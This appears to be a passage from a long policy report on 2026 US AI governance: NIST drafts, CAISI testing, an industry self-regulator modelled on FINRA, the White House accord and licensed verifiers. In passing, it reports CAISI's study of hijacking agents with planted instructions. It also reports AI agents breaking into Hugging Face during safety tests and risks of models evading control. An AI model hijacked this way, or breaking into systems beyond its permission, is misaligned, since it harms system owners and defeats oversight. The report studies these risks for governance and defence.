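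NIST originally considered covering systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed narrowing the scope to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. The July draft leaves system documentation to future work because NIST considers the practice less mature. That is a fair reason not to standardise it yet, but the omission will make the first zero draft least useful for agents.

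### Testing is further behind

The second zero draft covers testing, where committees most need help. NIST published an outline and took comments on it until September 2025, but its project page still listed only the outline at the end of July 2026. The planned text is a general framework for choosing tests. NIST says the draft won't focus on specific methods, so it won't give developers a common robustness test.

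Other NIST projects come closer to measurement. In August 2026 the agency released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The method suits organisations that need different things from a model, such as a hospital and a bank, but their results won't be comparable.

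A programme that NIST announced in July takes the opposite approach. It will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). A public agency is well placed to do this because it has no competing product to favour and can keep the test questions from every developer, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

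A small centre handles most of NIST's work on the most capable models. It began in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" Reshapes US AI Governance, Sparks Controversy* reports that its new tasks included helping the private sector develop voluntary standards, reaching voluntary agreements with developers, and looking for security flaws in foreign models. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

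CAISI's agreements give it access that a standards committee would be unlikely to get. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the agreements can allow testing before and after release and confidential exchange of results, and can waive the terms of service so that staff can try to break a model's safeguards. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

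CAISI's research on agents shows what a measurement agency can add. To study how attackers hijack agents with planted instructions, CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built an automated attacker that finds and improves attacks, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Under a standard based on this work, testers could report the effort needed for a successful attack, which would give buyers more information than a pass on a fixed list of attacks.

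In 2026 CAISI also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote agents that act securely for their users and work with one another's software. It received about 400 submissions on agent security and planned guidelines on the subject.

NIST AI 800-2, the agency's guidance on benchmark tests, covers the validity, transparency and reproducibility of automated evaluations. Bean and colleagues found published benchmarks weak in these areas, so the guidance addresses a real need, though evaluators don't have to follow it. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. A companion, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release. It is more a survey of the problem than a method a company could follow.

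### The June 2026 order on access before release

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's section on the scheme cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

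The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the centre might seem the natural body to run such a scheme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and only consult NIST. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, based on a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, so the centre could still do much of the testing.

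Officials finalised the framework in August but kept it private. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered. Classifying a test of hacking ability is reasonable because the details could help attackers. But customers can't ask for compliance with a test they aren't allowed to read, and independent laboratories can't repeat it. The scheme may make the country safer without giving other developers a standard to follow.

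### A small budget and frequent interference

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026 by including a loan, and says the British institute has almost six times that budget and more than three times CAISI's staff. Both budget comparisons imply that the British institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million.

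The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, and it influences standards mostly by finding faults and advising others. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. These documents may omit CAISI's findings, because it shares them with developers confidentially. Still, the comparison suggests that money and good connections inside government can matter more than legal powers.

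CAISI has also had unstable leadership and limits on what it can publish. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November the centre still had no permanent head. According to the Associated Press, officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

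The centre still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can do. Guidance explains how to test, but a committee deciding whether to adopt a method also needs to know how it worked on real models, which the suppressed reports would have shown outsiders.

Politics has also affected the content of NIST's documents. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A foreign company that had adopted the framework as a neutral technical text would have reason to wonder what the next administration will remove. Submitting zero drafts to ISO and IEC offers some protection, because no single government could then order a change.

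A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but developers still wouldn't have to use its methods. Federal purchasing could give them a reason to. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) assess the AI tools that GSA offers to agencies, according to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026). If agencies preferred products that did well on CAISI's tests, suppliers would take the tests seriously.

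### Why developers cooperate

Supporters of the arrangement see the lack of enforcement powers as an advantage. A developer that gives CAISI a model with its safeguards removed shows it the worst the model can do, and would probably consult its lawyers first if the testers could fine it. Industry also seems comfortable with NIST as an organiser. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's leadership in developing these early drafts essential, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

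The British institute's record supports this view, since it also gets access without being a regulator. But voluntary access lasts only as long as developers want it to, and they are most likely to withdraw it when they expect bad results. Developers also approve of NIST partly because it can't make them do anything.

The argument depends on developers believing that a test won't be used against them, which events in 2026 made harder. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's restricted models only days before the Commerce Department, its parent, imposed export controls on them. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision. Even so, the next developer asked for early access could reasonably worry about who else in the government will see the results.

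The Zero Drafts are much less exposed to this problem, because NIST can write a documentation template without access to unreleased models. NIST would struggle more to develop a realistic robustness test for the newest agents if their developers stopped cooperating.

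## The case for an industry-funded self-regulator

NIST relies on developers' goodwill and on funding from Congress. A self-regulator that developers had to join and pay for could avoid both problems. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and in 2026 a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and officials in the Trump administration all proposed something similar for AI. FINRA is a private organisation, but a federal agency supervises it and brokers can't work without joining it. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 would have no government supervisor, and its founders hadn't announced what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

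### How FINRA governs brokers

According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised American financial markets through self-regulatory organisations since 1934. Some of these organisations compete, so a company going public can list on the New York Stock Exchange or on Nasdaq, each of which has its own rules. But every brokerage firm, and every registered representative who trades securities, must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and its $1.3 billion budget, funded by industry fees, is nearly as large as the SEC's.

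FINRA writes rules on how brokers treat customers, supervise staff, keep records and prevent fraud. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the public then has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse it. A larger change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

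Suppose a broker tells a retired teacher that a risky fund is as safe as a savings account, because the fund pays him a high commission. FINRA's examiners can inspect his firm, investigate the sale and bring a case against him. It can fine him, make him repay her, suspend him or bar him from the business permanently. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If the bar is upheld, he can't simply join another brokerage, because every brokerage is under the same rules.

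### The argument for copying it

Thomas's case for an AI version starts with competition. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". If every developer had to pass the same tests, a careful developer would lose much less by taking them seriously. NIST can't offer this protection, because any developer can ignore its guidance.

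A self-regulator could also make better use of the knowledge inside the companies. Developers would lend it research and safety staff to help write the rules, and it could hire its own engineers at market rates, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year each. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computing. Industry fees would also be steadier than funding that Congress has to approve every year.

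An industry-funded self-regulator could also update standards quickly. An ISO or IEC standard usually takes three years, while FINRA often revises a rule in a few months and makes small changes immediately. An AI body with the same powers could replace a robustness test as soon as developers had learned to train their models to pass it. But FINRA can write rules quickly partly because regulators have long known what broker fraud looks like, whereas researchers are still working out what to measure in AI agents. A fast procedure would get a good test to developers sooner, but someone would still have to develop the test first.

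None of these advantages strictly requires a private body. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an ordinary regulator pay market salaries, collect fees from industry and skip the usual rulemaking timetable. Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these freedoms at once, but it has repeatedly given them to self-regulators, including those for futures trading and the electricity grid. This is a reasonable argument about what Congress is likely to pass, but it is less helpful in 2026 because Congress hasn't created an AI self-regulator either.

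### From a law student's article to a draft order

Thomas published the first of the two articles in April 2026, while a student at Harvard Law School. The article proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join a self-regulator. The self-regulator would deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and leave copyright and job losses to others. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer released the model without running them, the self-regulator could fine it, suspend the model or, in extreme cases, bar the company from the market.

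In June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI policy. According to Thomas, Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". OpenAI was more insistent on the role of government, arguing in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

The best-known proposal came in July from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body with federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". Developers of those models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of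 dangerous abilities such as hacking. Tests of agents could also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the body had shown that its assessment worked, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Starting with a voluntary stage makes sense, because a bad test does much less damage before it becomes law. Hassabis also wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually to write its own, which developers wouldn't see in advance. But the essay gives no criterion for deciding that the assessment has worked, so developers that dislike the results could keep arguing that the tests need more time. The compulsory stage would also need a new law. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes, in discussing the June order on government testing, that any actual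 regulation would have to come from Congress.

Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA. It would report to the SEC, which has decades of experience with self-regulators. But Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In a second article, published at the end of July, Thomas proposes putting the supervisor in the Commerce Department and building it around CAISI's testing staff.

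The second article also changed who would pay. In April, Thomas wanted developers to pay fees directly. With perhaps a dozen members, an average developer would supply about 8% of the budget, so a threat to stop paying would matter far more than at FINRA. By July, Thomas preferred to charge companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. That would weaken any one developer's hold over the body and also raise money from the use of foreign and open models on American computers.

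The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

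### The Frontier Model Forum and the Standards Authority

The industry already had a group for discussing such standards, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It coordinates its members' work on risk management. By April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas sees the Forum as an early form of self-regulator and originally wanted the government to recognise it as the official one. But it has no legal authority or government supervisor, and companies don't have to join.

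Three of the Forum's four founders want something stronger. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hadn't settled on a chief executive and had not contacted some of the people they were considering.

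SAFA's planned work covers several of the gaps in existing standards. 李 lists four main functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

Shared rules for reporting incidents would be useful even if the self-regulator had no power to punish. OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test, and other developers have disclosed similar break-ins. If every company had to report when an intrusion began, what access the agent had and how long staff took to notice, researchers could compare cases and look for common causes. An auditor could also check each report against the developer's logs.

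The founders hadn't decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. CAISI already evaluates frontier models, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to do additional testing. They hadn't agreed how the two would divide the work. A developer might therefore have to put a model through two sets of tests of the same abilities, and the model might pass one and fail the other. A sensible division would give CAISI the tests that need classified information and SAFA the rest, but that would require CAISI to cooperate with a body it doesn't supervise.

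Membership was undecided too. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but it didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. A sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations mainly to answer public concern.

### The White House accord

While the three companies planned SAFA, the White House negotiated a looser arrangement with a wider group. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

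Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which gives them another place to do some of SAFA's planned work.

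The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House set dates in a statement after a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to set up its own safety-monitoring team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to announce, by the same day, a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about boards was weaker, since each company would only "aim to" have an independent committee review its compliance by that date.

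These dates make the accord easier to check, because by February anyone can ask Meta or OpenAI to name its auditor. The sequence is odd, though, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The pledges also set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

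The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's controls met the company's own standards, even if those standards assumed a very weak attacker. SAFA could help by giving all auditors one set of requirements, if the signatories outside the founding group accepted it.

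That may be difficult in Meta's case. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord fits that view fairly well, because each company chooses its own controls and auditor. But Zuckerberg also described the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards, so Meta's position may be less fixed than it looks.

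| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US broker, by law | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Who can overrule its standards | The SEC | A federal overseer | No government body | No government body |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's examiners | The new body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA itself | An auditor that each company hires |
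| What happens after a failure | Anything from a fine to a permanent bar | Nothing compulsory at first; later, no US deployment | Undecided | No legal penalty |

### What SAFA would lack without an SEC

FINRA's rules bind brokers because the law makes membership a condition of doing business and the SEC can step in if FINRA is too lenient. SAFA would have neither mandatory membership nor a government agency overseeing it. Suppose its rules gave developers three days to report a break-in by one of their agents, and a member took two months. A body like FINRA could investigate, fine the company, and suspend the model if the company refused to cooperate. SAFA could publicly criticize the company or expel it, but the company could keep selling the model.

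A weak rule would be just as hard to correct. If SAFA's members gave themselves six months to report a break-in, no government agency could order them to shorten the deadline. Thomas believes members will want strict enforcement against one another because each rule burdens some companies more than others. That is plausible for a rule that mostly hurts one company, but less so for incident reporting, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all had embarrassing incidents during tests and could all benefit from a lenient rule.

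Supporters can reply that a voluntary body is better than waiting for Congress. The companies asked for federal oversight first, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the plan changed because the draft order lacked support within the administration. A voluntary body could try out its tests and reporting rules, and Congress could later make the good ones compulsory. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the government could buy AI only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI. This would put a public check on SAFA's rules and give companies a reason to follow them, but SAFA's founders would have to accept the oversight that their September plan left out.

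Thomas responds to fears of industry control by arguing that every form of regulation faces this danger, and that a self-regulator at least brings the industry's influence into a formal public process. The second article recommends a board with two or three more independent governors than industry governors. A majority of the industry governors would have to approve each candidate for an independent seat. Thomas wants independent governors whom developers respect, but this rule would let the industry block a critic with a good record of finding faults. The proposed supervisor could veto a candidate who was too friendly to the industry, but it couldn't appoint a critic whom the industry governors had rejected.

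### Constitutional limits

In American law, the private nondelegation doctrine limits Congress's power to let a private organisation make binding rules. A self-regulator's rules can't take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit them, according to Thomas. SAFA would avoid this problem as long as it remained voluntary, because it would have no legal power over anyone. To make SAFA's standards compulsory, Congress would have to add the government supervisor that the September plan omitted.

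The doctrine may also make an AI self-regulator slower than its supporters hope. In April, Thomas proposed that minor changes, such as a new version of a benchmark, should take effect immediately unless the supervisor suspended them. In July, Thomas wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules. The supervisor could perhaps reconcile the two by approving a general rule in advance, such as "agents must pass the current test of resistance to planted instructions", and letting the self-regulator's staff replace the test's questions. The supervisor would still have to monitor those changes, because a much easier test would amount to a new rule.

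A government supervisor also brings political risks. After the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the self-regulator's private board for independence. Its members would serve long, staggered terms, and the president could not dismiss them. CAISI's loss of its new director to the White House after four days strengthens this argument. But the supervisor would still approve the self-regulator's budget and rules. Thomas would limit its interference by requiring it to give reasons, take public comments and defend disputed decisions in court, and each of these steps would take time.

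### Rivals and open models

The companies that write the first standards could choose ones that suit their own products. In September, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. He objected to who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not to having guardrails.

Thomas replies that new rules would do little to keep competitors out of frontier AI, since developing a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. A safety test costing a few million wouldn't change much for a company that can afford to do so. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most start-ups and universities. These replies deal well with the cost of testing, but a standard can also exclude a rival by requiring something its product can't do.

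Open-weight models are the clearest example of how a safety rule could benefit the people who write it. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. A rule might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours. OpenAI could comply by switching off access to a model that it runs on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't, because thousands of people might already have copies. The rule might be justified for a model that can help make a biological weapon, but it would also remove a set of competitors.

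Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that some developers of open models feared the government's own review scheme would lead customers to choose closed models that looked "government-approved". A SAFA certificate could have the same effect if open models had no practical way to earn one.

The proposals treat open models differently. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board and apply the same tests to open and closed models. Thomas would leave open models out of the self-regulator and have the government supervisor set their rules, so that closed developers couldn't write rules for their competitors. The supervisor could test an open model at public expense and add it to a register if it passed. Companies that deployed it would have to attest that they hadn't weakened its safeguards. Thomas's approach seems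 fairer than leaving the decision to SAFA, though the tests would still need money and staff.

Foreign developers would have even less say. Thomas would require their models to meet American rules but deny the developers votes, partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for some tests. Other self-regulators treat foreign companies similarly. Still, a Chinese or European government is unlikely to accept SAFA's standards as international ones on these terms. For the longer run, Google has proposed that each country test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

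### Antitrust

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and SAFA would have three of the largest AI developers agree on conditions for releasing their products. FINRA can coordinate rival firms because Congress established its role by law. Thomas wants a similar exception for AI safety, and suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is protected from antitrust claims. Without such protection, SAFA's members would bear the antitrust risk themselves.

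The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Competitors regularly agree in ISO committees on how to test a product, and agreeing on a common method for measuring resistance to attacks wouldn't be very different. An agreement to delay releases is much closer to a restriction on competition. Hassabis's essay includes both kinds of agreement, since the body it proposes could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

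On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The suit concerns those statements rather than SAFA's standards, but it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep SAFA from discussing the pace of development, even though the pressure to release quickly is one of the main problems a self-regulator is supposed to solve.

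Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could issue guidance on which topics are safe for companies to discuss, and they wouldn't have to wait for Congress, but guidance wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. An exemption might, but it could also protect a rule that mainly kept a competitor's model off the market.

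## The case for licensed independent verifiers

Under licensed verification, the government would decide what AI developers must achieve, and private firms would compete to work out how to check it. The largest developers would have to hire one of these firms. Each firm would need a government licence, which it could lose for poor work. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning would instead put one private body in charge of the rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply licensed verification to catastrophic risks from AI, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

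### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed licensed private regulators in a 2017 book on the global economy. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) start by arguing that governments can't turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough. They also argue that when governments leave the job to industry standards bodies, private committees make choices that belong to voters, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation.

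They would therefore have the government set the goal and leave the methods to private regulators. The goal can be a number, such as how often a bank's system may approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the goal. The bank must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.

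A private regulator could write rules and inspect a bank in the usual way. It could also build software that continually tests the bank's AI and samples its transactions. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential, and that governments are unlikely to build them but firms competing for clients have a reason to invest in them.

A legislature might forbid the bank's loan system from refusing some ethnic groups more often than others without justification. One licensed firm might check this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and another by monitoring real decisions. Leaving the political question to the legislature would answer the NTIA's worry that standards bodies are badly placed to settle such questions.

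This approach might also work across borders. A firm could hold licences in several countries and adapt its checks to each country's goals, and governments could recognise one another's licensed firms. That seems easier than getting the United States, China and the European Union to agree on one detailed text. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem.

### How practice could become a standard

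Under this model, nobody has to agree on a common test at the start. Suppose one verifier lets its attackers revise their approach after each failure, and finds weaknesses that its competitors miss. When the government next reviews the other firms' licences, it could expect them to match that verifier. A standards committee could eventually write the method down, with several years of results to show that it works.

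However, a verifier with a better test has a commercial reason to keep it secret. The licensing agency would see every verifier's methods, so it would probably have to share the good ones itself.

Competition could also reward lenient verifiers. If one verifier takes ten weeks and usually insists on changes, while another takes two weeks and rarely does, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the private regulators against the goals it has set. That should work for bank fraud, because fraud happens often enough to measure. If one regulator's banks approve 5,000 fraudulent payments a month and another's similar banks approve 1,000, the government will soon notice.

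Catastrophes are so rare that counting them may not distinguish a strict verifier from a lenient one. Suppose each verifier has four clients. The strict one keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, while the lenient one allows 1 in 200. The chance that the strict verifier's clients get through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999^40, or about 96%. For the lenient verifier it is 0.995^40, or about 82%. Both would probably have clean records after a decade, even though the lenient verifier allows five times the annual risk.

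For catastrophic risk, the government has to examine near misses, repeat some of the verifiers' tests and judge their methods directly, instead of just waiting for outcomes. This takes much of the technical expertise that the government wasn't supposed to need under regulatory markets.

### Three sizes of developer

The most developed version of the idea in American legislation is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

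Duties increase with the size of the developer. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year |
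| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from a gradual expansion of regulation, but training methods keep getting cheaper. A company that built a dangerous model for $300 million in 2029 would have to publish a report and tell the government about any incidents, but it wouldn't need an auditor or a verifier.

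### "We did what we said" and "what we said was enough"

A large developer's annual audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier judges whether that framework and the developer's wider practices are good enough. A company could describe either as an independent safety audit, so the difference is easy to miss.

Suppose a developer's framework has a test for hacking ability. Before each release, staff have the model try to break into 50 simulated company networks, and they hold it back if it breaks into more than five. A new model breaks into three, the responsible executive signs the form, and the company releases the model. The annual auditor finds that staff ran the test, recorded it properly and applied the limit, so the company followed its framework.

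The licensed verifier notices that staff stopped each attempt after two hours, although a real attacker could leave the model running for a week. It repeats the test with a week for each network, and the model breaks into 21 of them, which shows that the company's stated plan wasn't enough.

The annual audit would still catch a different failure. If the framework had called for week-long tests and staff had cut them to two hours to meet a launch date, the auditor should have found and reported the departure. A developer needs both checks, but the bill would give the second only to the largest companies. For the others, the main safeguard against a weak framework would be the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department must write.

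The verifier also needs to know how much precaution is enough. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This puts the political choice in the law, as Hadfield and Clark want, but the standard is very loose. A model with benefits worth $40 billion a year would pass even if it had a 10% yearly chance of causing an accident that kills 5,000 people. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the expected loss is $6.5 billion a year, about a sixth of the benefits.

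The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and regulations could rule it out. But even a more cautious comparison would allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. It also wouldn't necessarily require an inexpensive precaution that halved the risk if the benefits already outweighed the risk without it.

### Licences and access

A firm that wanted to become an independent verification organisation would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for correcting faults, its staff's qualifications and its plan for keeping its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that the plan was adequate and the firm was independent of the AI industry.

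The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the firm's methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In that last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so verifiers would have a good reason to record the problems they find.

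The bill would also let verifiers see much more than outside testers can now. A developer would have to give them access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The verifier would send its full report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't persuade the verifier to soften the findings first. The public version could leave out trade secrets and security details, but officials could challenge excessive cuts. By contrast, when METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, the company could remove any non-public information from the published report.

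The Under Secretary could guard against leniency by ordering another assessment to check a verifier's findings. Verifiers would find it riskier to win clients with two-week inspections that found nothing if they knew a competitor might repeat their tests.

The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are less settled for licensed verifiers than for annual auditors. It forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. For verifiers, it leaves the rules to the Under Secretary, who must require disclosure of funding and checks on the ties of staff and leaders. The developer would still choose its verifier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor who expects the bill to cover only a "handful of companies", so losing one client could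 cost a verifier much of its income. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that who chooses and pays them affects what they report.

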